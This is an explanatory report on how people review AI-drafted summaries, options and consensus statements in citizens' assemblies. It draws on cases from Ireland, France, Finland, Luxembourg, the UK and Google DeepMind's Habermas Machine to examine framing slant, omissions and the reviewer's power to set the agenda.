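# Human review of AI-drafted options and consensus statements in group deliberation

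## AI-drafted options and the people who check them

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, picked largely by lottery to resemble the wider population, who meet over several days to learn about a public question, discuss it and recommend what a government should do. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums have been held worldwide. Some organisers now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to turn what members say into summaries, policy options or statements of common ground. Someone then has to decide whether those texts are fit to put before the group. This may be a facilitator, who is trained to run the discussion without taking sides, or some of the members.

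### From table talk to a vote

In most places, participants speak or write, and an AI system condenses their contributions into a short text, the AI draft. Some drafts set out a policy option, and others are consensus statements, which are meant to express what most or all members can accept. A reviewer, who may be a facilitator or a participant, approves, edits or rejects the draft. When several participants review drafts on behalf of everyone else, they form a review panel. The group then discusses the approved or edited drafts and votes on them.

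Assemblies need condensed texts because no member hears the whole discussion. Organisers usually split a large group into tables of six to eight people, so each member of a 40-person assembly hears only one of five or more simultaneous conversations and learns about the others only from someone's summary.

The assembly on public spaces that Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg's second-largest city, held between March and June 2026 illustrates how much members' ideas are condensed. Anton and Thielen (2026) describe the process in *Recommendations & Final Report*, on behalf of Snakke & Co., the firm that ran the assembly. Over three sessions the 40 members produced 91 "guiding ideas", many of which overlapped or repeated one another in different languages. These were grouped into four thematic clusters before the fifth session. Four groups of members then drafted recommendations, each from one cluster,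 and together produced twelve headings with eighty specific actions under them. The groups read each other's drafts, the city administration commented on feasibility, and members amended the wording before they voted.

The 91 ideas were sorted into four piles, and each group started from its own pile. The sorting therefore determined which residents would write up each idea and which other ideas would appear beside it.

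At the Esch assembly, a phone on each table ran Dembrane, a platform that transcribes and analyses conversations. *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* (2026), by DemocracyNext, a research institute that helped to design the assembly, reports that members and facilitators reviewed the software's analysis together at the end of each discussion and corrected its errors. The corrected version went to the closing plenary. Anton and Thielen add that the team used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, to structure documents and for "drafting support", and that the facilitators reviewed all AI-assisted output. They do not list the texts that the model helped to draft, and members wrote the first recommendations themselves. Esch is therefore good evidence that assemblies use AI-written summaries under human review, but much weaker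 evidence that they let AI write the options.

### Where assemblies use AI drafting now

Most of this work is still experimental. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) covers 50 uses of AI in public participation across 22 countries and finds that governments mostly adopt the tools ad hoc or as pilots. Sorting and summarising citizens' submissions is among the most common uses. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, collected these examples through desk research, so its figures don't show how common AI drafting is overall.

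In one example, from Deschutes County in Oregon, thirty residents met over two weekends to discuss youth homelessness and made 23 recommendations. A platform from the non-profit Cortico transcribed the sessions and helped the facilitators make sense of them. A Finnish pilot in winter 2025 went further and used AI in the writing itself. Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, in *Supporting Citizens' Assemblies with AI Tools*, describe how it tested generative AI for summarising, prioritising and editing the arguments in the assembly's written statement. The assembly had 54 participants, drawn from almost 200 volunteers after 8,000 invitations, according to the University of Turku's *Citizens' Assembly on Energy*. Of the three tasks, prioritising probably matters most for the outcome, because an argument that ranks too low may not reach the reader, while an edited one still does.

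Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) want to go well beyond pilots. In *Position*, they propose that language models replace teams of trained facilitators in summarising and clustering thousands of contributions. The best-known system built for this purpose is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which writes statements of common ground from participants' written opinions.

Much of the appeal of AI drafting is that it could save staff time. The OECD reports that a British government consultation with 30,000 responses takes a team of 25 analysts about three months, and that the government runs some 600 consultations a year. The government's AI unit built a tool called Consult to find the themes in such responses. In tests on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, Consult sped up the review and identified themes well, but it had trouble detecting missing themes, and the analysts wanted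 more control over some of the steps. The time savings may not carry over to an assembly, where participants talk with each other instead of sending in separate responses. The trouble with missing themes matters more in an assembly, because a view left out of a draft may never be discussed again.

### Why the draft carries power

Enríquez and colleagues maintain that AI can summarise contributions without making judgements or reaching conclusions on participants' behalf, which would make drafting a service like taking minutes. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, an essay on how governments listen to the public, argues instead that every act of compression determines what becomes visible and what disappears. The second view is hard to reject, because a paragraph summarising two hours of talk leaves out nearly all of it, and any omission involves a choice about what matters.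 Enríquez and colleagues themselves acknowledge that minority viewpoints are often underrepresented in the text language models are trained on and in the summaries they produce.

A small invented case makes the stakes easier to see. Twelve residents discuss whether their city should charge drivers to enter the centre.

- Seven support the charge.
- Three oppose it, because people who work night shifts have no buses and must drive.
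- Two support it only if disabled drivers are exempt.

Suppose the group of twelve residents recommends a proposal only if two-thirds of them, or eight people, vote for it. If the option reads "introduce a road charge", seven people vote for it, so it fails and driving into the centre stays free. If the option reads "introduce a road charge, with an exemption for disabled drivers", it gets nine votes and passes, provided that the seven original supporters do not mind the exemption. The wording of the option changes the result even though the residents hold the same opinions in both cases.

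The choice of options can matter as much as the wording of a statement. Neither option above mentions buses, yet the three opponents' reason suggests a remedy: tying the charge to a night bus service might have won some of them over. If no draft includes that option, they can only vote no, and they will be recorded as opposing a road charge when their complaint was about buses.

Whoever decides which options a group votes on, or in what form or order, is an agenda setter. The term usually suggests someone acting deliberately, such as a committee chair who holds back an awkward motion. An AI draft can have the same effect without anyone intending it. If a proposal needs an exemption to pass, and the draft omits it because only two of twelve people mentioned it, the proposal fails just as it would if an opponent had removed the exemption.

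Wording can also directly influence what people think. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that opinion poll results can be sensitive to how a question is worded. This applies only partly to assemblies, because a person answering a poll may give the question a few seconds, while an assembly member has had hours of discussion. Shutaro Aoyama, who helped develop a tool that prompts people to examine their own views, argues that openness about how a system works can deal with deliberate bias, but that question order and summary language will still shape thought. Chwalisz and colleagues quote Aoyama's name for the failure in which software composes a coherent view and presents it to people as their own: "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience, or how easy a product is to use). Individuals using Aoyama's tool can at least compare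 the text with what they think, but no assembly member has the whole group's view in mind to compare a draft with.

Framing slant is wording, emphasis, order or omission that favours one side without stating anything false. "Most residents support a road charge" is true of the twelve residents, but it is slanted if the draft stops there. Slant is harder to deal with than an invented fact, because a reviewer can use the transcript to show that nobody said the invented fact. Every sentence in a slanted draft passes that check, and the reviewer has to argue instead about what deserved a mention, how prominently, and in whose terms. Reasonable people will disagree about some of that, so there is no single neutral draft to restore.

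### What can go wrong with the reviewer

The obvious precaution is to have a person review the AI's draft before the group sees it. Chwalisz and colleagues favour having a facilitator review a first-pass AI summary, which the group then questions and revises. They warn against organisers giving the transcripts to a language model and presenting the result to the group as "what you said". One co-author, Jorim Theuns, co-founded Dembrane, so the paper is not a disinterested assessment of such tools, but it does report practitioners' discomfort with them. One facilitator called sorting ideas into themes the heart of the process and thought that handing this over to AI would make the result worse.

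The precaution works only if the reviewer checks the draft. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, and the OECD lists overreliance on AI systems among the risks of using them in public participation. Rubber-stamping means approving a draft without doing a check that could have revealed a fault. Automation bias is one cause, but a reviewer who distrusts the software may also rubber-stamp drafts for lack of time or materials. For example, a facilitator who was at another table might receive the draft about the road charge ten minutes before the plenary and read every word with care. Nothing in the draft shows that three people talked about night buses, so the facilitator cannot find the omission without going back to the transcript or asking someone who was there. If the facilitator does neither, the group learns very little about the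 draft from the approval.

Human review of AI drafts raises the questions of whether the reviewer catches slant and whether the reviewer becomes a new agenda setter. Anyone with the authority to repair a draft can also change what the group votes on, and the group may never see the earlier version.

A reviewer's edit can be faithful to the discussion and still reverse the result. In the road charge example, a passive reviewer approves "introduce a road charge", and the proposal fails with seven votes. A more active reviewer notices that two residents asked for an exemption and adds it, and the proposal passes with nine. Adding the night buses as well, or instead, would have been just as faithful to what people said. Accuracy does not determine which of these edits to make, so the reviewer has to rely on their own sense of what matters, even if they are honest and have no view on road charges.

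The rate of edits is hard to interpret. Reviewers may change little because the drafts were good or because they didn't check them, and they may change a lot because they were checking carefully or because they were steering the text. Telling these apart requires comparing the original contributions with the text before and after review.

Organisers who try to catch more slant in AI-drafted options tend to give reviewers more influence over them, and those who try to limit that influence tend to miss more slant. If organisers tell reviewers to correct only plain errors, the reviewers have less influence, but slanted framing gets through because a slanted draft need not contain any plain errors. If organisers tell reviewers to rewrite whatever seems unbalanced, the reviewers catch more slant but also put more of their own idea of balance into the options. The same reviewer can also fail in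 both ways. A tired facilitator may approve nine drafts with little scrutiny and then rewrite the tenth, which is about a subject the facilitator cares about.

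## How citizens' assemblies check the wording of options without AI

An assembly that uses no AI needs people to condense many conversations into a text short enough to vote on. Members discuss the question at small tables while note-takers write down their ideas. Staff sort the notes into themes, and a small team, often the chair with some officials and experts, then drafts recommendations or a ballot paper. Members discuss the draft and ask for changes before they vote.

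Members usually see little of the sorting and drafting. How much of it they can undo afterwards depends on how much time they get and whether they may add options or only correct existing ones. Organisers have handled this in quite different ways.

| Arrangement | Who writes the text | Who can change it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Irish assembly on abortion | Chair, officials and experts | Members, just before each vote, if the chair allows the change |
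| Irish assembly on biodiversity | Chair and officials, from summaries of the sessions | Members, in discussions before an online vote |
| French climate convention | Members, then a committee of lawyers | Members before the lawyers start; lawyers while they put the measures into legal form |
| Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review | Members of the panel | Members, until they finish their statement |
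| Deliberative Polling | Organisers | An advisory committee, before participants arrive |

### The Irish ballots on abortion

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends on the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's. Its chair, the judge Mary Laffoy, had hoped to finish in four, but she told the Oireachtas (2017), the Irish parliament, that she added a weekend solely for preparing recommendations, partly so that members' input could go into the ballot paper. An earlier body, the Constitutional Convention, had prepared its ballot papers and voted on them in a single Sunday morning, according to a comparison by the Citizens' Assembly (2023).

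The transcript of the last weekend, published by the Citizens' Assembly (2017), shows almost every step in drafting and approving the ballots. Members sent in suggestions in March, and the secretariat, a team of officials, collated them. Laffoy then drafted the ballots with the secretariat and a group of legal and medical experts. The drafting took perhaps 15 hours, and members received the draft before Easter. At the meeting, Laffoy explained the wording of each ballot. Members usually discussed it in private at their tables, then put questions and amendments to the experts in public. They approved the final wording by a show of hands before voting in secret.

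By the third ballot, members had decided to replace the existing article and had to choose whether the constitution should leave the matter to parliament (Option 1) or deal with it directly (Option 2). In the draft presented in *Explanation of Wording on Draft Ballot 3* (Laffoy, 2017), both options covered "termination of pregnancy and any rights of the unborn". A member speaking for one table was worried that neither option mentioned the mother's rights and proposed adding them to both. The experts agreed that this would make the options more balanced. After some discussion of whether "woman" was too broad, the text became "any rights of the pregnant woman".

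This omission slanted the framing. The chair, the secretariat, the experts and a steering group had all missed it, but members noticed it within an afternoon.

Another member wanted to delete "any rights of the unborn" from Option 1 because they feared the phrase would restore the old article in new words. Oran Doyle, one of the legal experts, replied that without it, a court might later find such rights elsewhere in the constitution and use them to limit parliament. Laffoy, the chair, let members vote on adding the woman's rights but refused to put the deletion to them. Doyle may well have been right about the law, but Laffoy was using an agenda setter's power when she decided which amendments the assembly could consider. She did so in front of the members and on a live stream, after both sides had given their reasons.

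Careful drafters also miss small differences in wording. While printing the revised ballot, staff noticed that Option 2 referred to a "new" constitutional provision and Option 1 only to a provision. Members voted unanimously to remove "new".

The next day's ballot changed much more. *Explanation of Wording on Draft Ballot 4B* (Laffoy, 2017) listed eight reasons for which abortion might be lawful, and members could set a time limit for each. Some members wanted to remove "serious" from "serious risk" to the woman's health. Others objected to separating physical from mental health, and members at several tables wanted to add socio-economic reasons. The experts mostly kept the disputed wording and put the alternative next to it, which brought the list to thirteen. Doyle argued that deleting options would let the majority stop other members from expressing their preferences.

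The results show how much one word can matter:

- With "serious", 76 members would allow abortion in at least some cases of risk to physical health. Without it, 66 would.
- For mental health, support fell from 74 to 63.
- For health in general, it fell from 77 to 65.

The word "serious" changes the substance of the question, so these differences do not measure the effect of slanted wording. They show what the assembly would not have learned if the drafters had picked only one version. All six versions won a majority, but the margins could matter to a parliament deciding how far to go.

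Members voted 60 to 23 in favour of abortion for socio-economic reasons, an option missing from the original draft. One of the experts, a lawyer, had said that the option of abortion without any restriction as to reasons already covered it. Members also backed that broader option, by 52 votes to 29, but its supporters most often chose a time limit of 12 weeks, while supporters of abortion for socio-economic reasons most often chose 22.

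The assembly took less care over votes on wording than over votes on substance. Members cast their ballots on substance in voting booths, and a retired returning officer oversaw the count. Officials mostly judged votes on wording by eye from a show of hands, although Laffoy repeatedly offered a count. Laffoy, who had led the drafting, also had a casting vote on the ballots. When members split 25 to 25 over the time limit for abortion after rape, she chose 22 weeks over no limit.

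The sharpest dispute of the weekend was over the second ballot, whose wording nobody had asked to change. Members chose between deleting the article and replacing or amending it. Laffoy's introduction drew on a paper by the barrister Brian Murray and stressed that the legal effects of simple deletion were uncertain. Members voted 50 to 39 to replace or amend the article. That afternoon, a member said 13 people were concerned that Laffoy had emphasized this uncertainty just before the vote, without other legal opinions. Laffoy reviewed her notes, found nothing misleading and saw no basis for a new ballot. Another member was angry at the suggestion that the assembly had been misled.

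Six members changing sides would have reversed the result, but the transcript does not show how the 13 voted or whether a different introduction would have changed their votes. Abortion Rights Campaign's *What actually happened at the Citizens' Assembly?* also criticises the assembly for relying too heavily on one legal expert, though the group wanted outright repeal and so had a stake in the matter. Laffoy had reported Murray's view that parliament would most likely be free to legislate, but the complaint was about emphasis and timing, which accurate notes don't address. Checking the text of an option is therefore not enough if someone introduces it with a slanted explanation.

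### The biodiversity assembly

Ireland's later assembly on biodiversity loss, which met in 2022 and 2023, had far more text to get through. Its chair, the science communicator and academic Aoibhinn Ní Shúilleabháin, describes in *Reflections from the Chair* (2026) how an Irish chair reviews summary reports of the sessions with the secretariat and drafts recommendations from them. Members then discuss, refine and vote on the drafts. They can also influence the programme earlier on. For example, a session on the rights of nature took place only because members asked for it.

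The terms of reference set by parliament are the only formal document that lays down the chair's functions, and the chair is the sole judge of proceedings. Ní Shúilleabháin acknowledges that the role carries a lot of power and thinks others involved in running the assembly should keep it under review.

According to the *Report of the Citizens' Assembly on Biodiversity Loss* (Ní Shúilleabháin, Carey and colleagues, 2023), the assembly made 159 recommendations. A programme for November 2022 set aside one hour for table discussion of draft recommendations that already had broad agreement, followed by a plenary session after lunch (Citizens' Assembly, 2022). RTÉ's *Citizens' Assembly on Biodiversity Loss agrees wording of almost 100 recommendations* reports that by the end of the last meeting, members had agreed the wording of almost 100 additional recommendations and would vote on them online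 the following week.

Members examined at least one phrase closely. The Irish Times' *Citizens’ Assembly on biodiversity loss calls for switch to more plant-based diet* (2023) reports that a recommendation about "eating less meat" became one about "eating a more plant-based diet". Ní Shúilleabháin called this one of the assembly's "more robust discussions". The new wording emphasises what people would eat rather than what they would give up. It also changes the meaning slightly, since someone can add lentils to their diet without eating less beef. This example does not show that members examined all 159 recommendations as closely, and the timetable makes that unlikely.

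### Lawyers in the French climate convention

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate, a body of 150 people drawn by lot, added lawyers to the process. President Macron had promised to pass its proposals on "unfiltered" to the government, parliament or voters. According to an article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, this could mean either that he was committing himself to adopt the proposals as they stood or that the members had to produce ready-to-use legal texts.

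A legal drafting committee helped with those texts and described its methods in Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Méthodologie suivie par le comité légistique pour réaliser la transcription juridique* (2020). The committee says the convention's governance committee told it to put members' measures into legal form as they stood after the session of 6 to 8 March 2020, starting with the simplest measures and those most likely to reduce greenhouse gas emissions.

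Putting a measure into legal form involves choices that the members who proposed it may not have made. If members propose to "restrict advertising for the most polluting cars", the lawyer has to decide which cars count, what a restriction includes and when it begins. A high pollution threshold could leave most car advertising unrestricted while keeping every word of the members' proposal. The order of work also matters, because complicated measures may get their legal text later than simple ones.

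Terra Nova's *Citizen's Climate Convention*, written by a co-chair of the governance committee, cites the convention as evidence that citizens can make proposals "close in their wording to real laws". They probably can with this kind of help, but the convention doesn't show how close they would have come without it. Fourniau, another member of the governance committee, argues that anyone who wants to make citizens' assemblies permanent has to address the power of the people who steer and organise them.

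In Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Analyse juridique PJL* (2021), the lawyers later compared the government's climate bill with their own legal versions of the convention's proposals, noting where the terms differed and what legal effect each difference had. This makes it much easier to see what the government changed, and the method could be useful elsewhere. But because the comparison starts from the lawyers' versions, it would not reveal a change they had introduced when they first turned a member's proposal into legal language.

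### Oregon and Deliberative Polling

In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of around two dozen voters studies an upcoming statewide ballot measure. The panel can't change the measure, but it writes a short statement for the official voters' pamphlet with its main findings and the reasons for and against. Because the statement is for other voters, the panel has to set out the case for a side that many of its members may reject.

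Deliberative Polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, gives participants no drafting role. Organisers survey a random sample, bring the participants together to discuss an issue and survey them again. Beforehand, an advisory committee that includes people with opposing views checks the briefing materials for balance.

Opponents are useful reviewers because each has a motive to find wording that hurts their own side, but they have less reason to notice a concern that neither side shares. In the earlier example of the road charge, a committee of motorists' groups and clean-air campaigners might agree on a balanced text that leaves out the night buses. An AI draft of what a group said needs to be checked for both balance and faithfulness to the discussion, and the committee can check only for balance because it works before the participants have spoken.

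### What facilitators do with members' words

Facilitators do much of their checking at the table. Good practice is to write down participants' own words and read the text back to them. Many facilitators also ask whether anyone cannot live with a sentence, because people who stay quiet when asked if they agree may still have a serious objection. If the group settles on one position, the facilitator should keep the minority's reasons in the notes.

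In the Irish abortion transcript, one facilitator read out two comments and said they were a minority view at the table. Another said that the table had mixed views before passing on a member's objection that "on request" sounded flippant. The ballot later used "no restriction as to reasons" instead.

A third facilitator asked the experts to add women's autonomy over their reproductive system to the list of reasons. An expert replied that the option of abortion without restriction already covered it. The facilitator then relayed a correction from a member at the table, who wanted the principle written down because it did not appear anywhere. The exchange took a minute or two and didn't change the ballot, but it corrected the expert's understanding of the request. The member could make the correction because they were sitting there, listening to the facilitator report their view.

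Training for this kind of work can be thorough. For *The Magic Sauce*, Epstein and Leshed (2016) interviewed moderators at RegulationRoom, a Cornell University website where the public could comment on proposed US federal rules. The moderators were mostly law students, who learned active listening, neutral and open-ended questioning, conflict resolution and plain-language writing. New moderators had to discuss their draft replies with instructors and get them approved until they were proficient. Even experienced moderators consulted the instructors about difficult comments.

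As in the review of AI drafts, a more experienced person checked the text before the public saw it. But these texts were replies to individual commenters, who could respond if a moderator had misunderstood them. The workload was also modest. In a 115-day consultation on debt collection, moderators posted 250 responses to 956 comments. At that pace, an instructor could talk through a draft with a student, which would be much harder with hundreds of summaries due in a single morning.

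Epstein and Leshed found that the moderators concentrated on keeping the comments in order and drawing useful information out of commenters. Both served the immediate purpose of giving the government better comments, but the researchers worried that this could crowd out the longer-term aim of helping people learn to take part in policymaking. A facilitator who edits a summary faces a similar conflict, since officials may find a tidy paragraph more useful than a faithful record of participants' confusion.

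Other facilitators see their job in more political terms. In *Opening the black box* (Zubizarreta and Escobar, 2024), Oliver Escobar, who studies democratic innovation at the University of Edinburgh, says the facilitator's role is to alter the inequalities of power that people bring into the room. Rosa Zubizarreta, a professional facilitator, adds that power dynamics also exist in groups without a facilitator, where nobody interrupts them. Escobar wants facilitators' work to be more visible so that others can support and scrutinise it.

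These views could lead to different edits of the same draft. Suppose one confident member spoke for twenty minutes about parking and a quiet member spoke once about wheelchair access. A facilitator who wants the summary to reflect the discussion might give parking most of the space, while one who sees the job as correcting inequalities might put wheelchair access first. Each could defend the edit as fair, and instructing them to "be neutral" would not settle which edit to make.

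*Matching Facilitation Methods to Deliberative Purposes*, published in the Deliberative Democracy Digest, says there are "no standards for what 'appropriate facilitation' entails". It describes facilitation as something of a black box, and its small comparison of methods suggests that different methods serve different purposes. An organiser who promises that "trained facilitators" will review AI drafts has therefore said little about what they will check. The organiser also needs to say whether reviewers should aim for a proportionate summary, extra protection for minority views or something else.

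### What carries over to AI drafts

Much of the Irish procedure would work just as well with an AI draft, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the first version. Members can see the text days before the vote, ask for changes in public and hear why the chair refuses one. If they disagree about a phrase, the organisers can put both versions to a vote. The French method of setting two texts side by side would also work, provided that the comparison starts from what members said rather than from a summary.

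Asking the drafter to explain the wording transfers less well to AI-drafted text. When a member asked why the Irish ballot mentioned "any rights of the unborn", one of its drafters could explain that "any" was there to avoid assuming that such rights existed. Members could then judge whether the word achieved that. A language model can also give a reason for its wording, but the reason may be a plausible one made up afterwards. Reviewers should therefore judge the wording itself and treat the model's explanation with caution.

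The biggest difference is how much of the discussion the reviewer remembers. A facilitator's memory of an hour at a table is imperfect and may favour whoever spoke most vividly, but it is independent of the draft. A facilitator who receives a summary of forty tables has such a memory of only one. Even if the summary reads smoothly and matches that table, this is little evidence that it is accurate about the other thirty-nine.

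Transcripts help only if someone has time to read them. Forty tables talking for an hour at 150 words a minute produce about 360,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 24 hours to read them, not counting time to compare them with the draft. Forty facilitators could each check the part of the draft about their own table in a few minutes, but only if the draft keeps the tables separate. Once the AI system has merged the tables' points into one paragraph, a facilitator can still look for a missing point but can't tell how much weight the other tables gave it.

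## How review of AI drafts is organised

Organisers have to decide who reviews AI drafts and what the reviewers may do with them. Suppose a facilitator notices that a draft about the road charge leaves out the night buses. A facilitator who is allowed to edit can add a sentence about them, but one who can only approve or reject the draft must either discard a mostly sound text or accept the omission.

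A reviewer can have four kinds of power over a draft, and many procedures combine them.

| The reviewer may | What the reviewer sees | What happens next | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | One finished draft | The group gets the draft, or the AI system writes another | With nothing to put in its place, the reviewer passes a flawed draft |
| Choose among several drafts | Two or more versions of the same discussion | The group gets the chosen version | All the versions may share an omission |
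| Edit freely | One draft, ideally with the transcript | The group gets the edited text | Editing takes time, and nobody checks the edits |
| Send back with criticism | One draft | The AI system writes a new version | The new version may ignore the criticism or bring in another fault |

Approving or rejecting a whole draft takes the least time, and it works well enough against obvious faults, such as a summary of the wrong table's discussion. It works poorly against slant because most of a slanted draft is fine. A rejection without comment also gives the AI system no information about the fault, so the next draft may repeat it.

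### Choosing and editing in the Finnish assembly

The Finnish Citizens' Assembly on Energy, which met in January and February 2025, tried several review arrangements with the same people. *Tekoäly puntaroivan kansalaiskeskustelun tukena* (Jäske, Leino and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers used ChatGPT to condense members' questions for the expert speakers.

At the first meeting, small groups wrote as many questions as they liked, and ChatGPT turned them all into nine. At the second, each group agreed on its own questions without AI. The third meeting covered two topics. For energy poverty, ChatGPT again wrote nine questions from everyone's suggestions. For energy advice, each group's facilitator had ChatGPT condense that group's questions into two. The members could not change the wording and could only decide which question to ask and which to keep in reserve.

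Members rated the questions from 0 to 10 after each meeting:

| Meeting | Who wrote the questions | Varied | Useful | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ChatGPT | 7.0 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| Second | Members | 7.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Third | ChatGPT, with no editing by members | 5.9 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

The ban on editing can explain only part of the low scores at the third meeting, because members had already found their own questions much less useful and clear than ChatGPT's first set. The topics had become narrower, and Jäske and colleagues think ChatGPT's general, descriptive questions suited the introductory first day better than the later days.

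The questions that ChatGPT dropped are stronger evidence than the scores. Its first set left out "why" questions and questions that challenged an expert's main message, such as whether Finland has to be part of the power exchange and what would happen if it left. At the third meeting, facilitators found that ChatGPT had written the same questions for almost every group, and some members called them too general or too "nice". After the second meeting, the experts had told the organisers that members' own questions put them in a difficult position.

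If neither draft contains the awkward question, members can't recover it by choosing between them. One facilitator suggested running the same prompt several times and letting a person pick the best and most varied result. That would help if the drafts left out different things. But ChatGPT wrote nearly identical questions from different groups' material, so several drafts from the same material might well leave out the same things.

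Members had much more control over the facts in their final statement. ChatGPT condensed 27 draft claims into a list of at most ten, which the organisers emailed to members before the fourth meeting. At the meeting, small groups judged whether each claim was relevant, reliable and understandable, and edited the claims in response to other groups' comments. Members then voted, and the eight most popular claims went into the statement. A fact-check of those eight found only one correction to make.

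The main difficulty was time. Members rated how finished the facts seemed at 4.7 out of 10, and facilitators rated it at 3.6. The meeting was on Zoom, so each facilitator had to type the edits into a shared document, show it on screen now and then, and keep the discussion going. One group found other groups' final wording imprecise and illogical. Its facilitator wanted one more round, in which a different group would check each edited claim.

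For the recommendations, the organisers gave ChatGPT the smaller job of grouping more than 120 suggestions under headings. Members merged and rewrote the suggestions over the last two meetings before adopting 22. Facilitators thought the grouping worked well and helped remove duplicates, but wanted people to check it in case interesting details got lost.

Jäske and colleagues conclude that AI output should always go back to the people who produced the material, with enough time to edit it. They also want members to examine it together during the deliberation, not just send in individual feedback. One assembly is weak evidence for a general rule, but the reasoning is sound, because the person who asked an awkward question is the most likely to notice if the AI output omits it.

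### Review at the table in Esch

The assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette came close to following this advice, because members and facilitators corrected Dembrane's analysis together while they still remembered what people had said. They used what DemocracyNext calls a "verify" feature, which let them edit anything the software had misrepresented. The assembly worked in seven languages, and according to Chwalisz and colleagues, each member received a summary in their own language at the end of the day, which facilitators had reviewed.

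People at the table knew things that the transcript could not show. Dembrane did not identify speakers, so its transcript did not distinguish four people raising a point from one person raising it four times. Members could also pause the recording to speak off the record. An official who checked the statement "most of the table agreed" against the transcript a week later could not tell whether it was true.

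The translations were harder to check. A French-speaking table could correct the French analysis, but its members could not necessarily read the versions that other tables received. One facilitator who spoke no French followed the French discussions through English translations. These were useful, but the facilitator could not tell a translation error from something the table had said. Many members in Esch were comfortable in several languages and could compare versions. In most cities, organisers would need interpreters for this.

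DemocracyNext does not report the number of corrections. The Esch case therefore shows that participants at a table can review their own summary at the end of a discussion, but not how many errors such a review catches.

### Officials who check a consultation tool

Much better figures are available for Consult, the British government's consultation tool. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) recorded every correction that officials made in the Scottish test. The government unit that built the tool also produced the evaluation.

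Officials reviewed Consult's work at two points. At the first, four of them looked at its proposed list of themes for each question, along with a longer list from an earlier step and some example responses. They could suggest merging, splitting, adding or renaming themes, and an engineer then updated the list. This amounts to sending a draft back with criticism, and the officials found the process slow and mentally demanding.

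Consult then matched the themes to the individual responses. Six officials divided the responses among themselves. For each response, they saw the text and a list of themes with Consult's choices ticked, and they changed the ticks where they disagreed. They left 60% of the responses unchanged. In the rest, they added themes they thought were missing 1,671 times and removed themes they thought were wrong 763 times. The median check took 23 seconds.

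The Scottish officials kept Consult's choice of themes for 60% of responses and changed it for the rest. Two officials who independently sorted the same responses in an earlier test agreed about as often, choosing exactly the same themes 62% of the time. However, the Scottish officials saw Consult's choices before making their own, which may have raised the agreement.

The corrections made during review changed the ranking of some themes. On the question Makinson and colleagues use as an illustration, the two most common themes swapped places, which could change what a report names as the most common concern. The leading theme fell from 318 mentions to 250, and the runner-up rose from 277 to 329. On two other questions, one theme moved five places. Makinson and colleagues consider ranking more important for policy than exact counts, and they are a little generous in calling the effect on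 it negligible.

The officials also labelled 793 responses "Other", meaning that the response made a relevant point that no theme on the list fitted. Consult used the label 47 times. Some of the officials' "Other" labels were mistakes or just marked a negative response, but others pointed to important themes missing from the list. The officials later said that most of these themes had been on the longer list, which they had when they signed off the shorter one. They noticed the gaps only when they read responses one at a time.

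Officials may do less of this reading in future. The UK government said after the Scottish test that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response. They would still review the themes and the sorting through a dashboard with filters and a search function. UKTN's *AI tool was used in decision to abolish Ofwat* (2025) reports that experts spent 22 hours checking the results for a review of the water sector that had more than 50,000 responses. That is less than two seconds per response, so they cannot have read them all. At the 23 seconds per response taken in the Scottish test, checking 50,000 would take about 320 hours.

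A dashboard works well for checking a theme that officials already have in mind. For example, they can open "safety of clinics" and see whether the responses belong there. It helps much less with a theme that nobody has named, because the dashboard has no entry for it.

Only some of this applies to an assembly. Ticking a box is easier than rewriting a paragraph, so a reviewer of prose drafts may correct less than the Scottish officials did, even when the drafts are no better. Officials also lack members' memory of the discussion, and they may work for the department that must respond to the recommendations. But they can do the work in paid hours, so they are the most realistic choice for checking very large amounts of text.

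### A panel of participants

An assembly can also delegate the review to a few of its members. Democratic Odyssey (2025) describes a similar arrangement in its pilot citizens' assembly, although the group's job was not to check AI drafts. Members volunteered for a drafting committee, which considered feedback on the assembly's Citizen Charter and worked tentative proposals into the text. The whole assembly was to review the result at its last in-person meeting, in Vienna.

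A review panel for AI drafts could follow the same pattern. Its members would see the drafts and transcripts from all the tables, correct the drafts and pass them on to the assembly. With one member from each table, the panel would include someone who remembered each discussion. This is easy to arrange with six tables, but with forty the panel would be as large as the whole assembly in Esch and would have to split into small tables itself.

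Volunteers for a review panel are likely to be the members with the most free time or the strongest views, and they may miss omissions that other members would notice. The other members may also check the draft less carefully because they assume the panel has caught any faults. A final review by the whole assembly protects against both problems, but only if members get enough time and can see what the panel changed.

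### The Habermas Machine

In the best-studied arrangement, every participant reviews the drafts. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is modelled on a mediator who meets each side privately and then proposes something they can all accept. Participants write to the system and do not talk to each other. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in a series of experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five. The groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each question took about 15 minutes:

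1. Each participant privately writes an opinion. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate statements that try to express common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, based on that person's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election, and the most successful statements go to the group.
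5. Participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to write revised statements. Participants rank those too, then say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

Participants can therefore choose among drafts and send one back with criticism, but they can't edit the text themselves.

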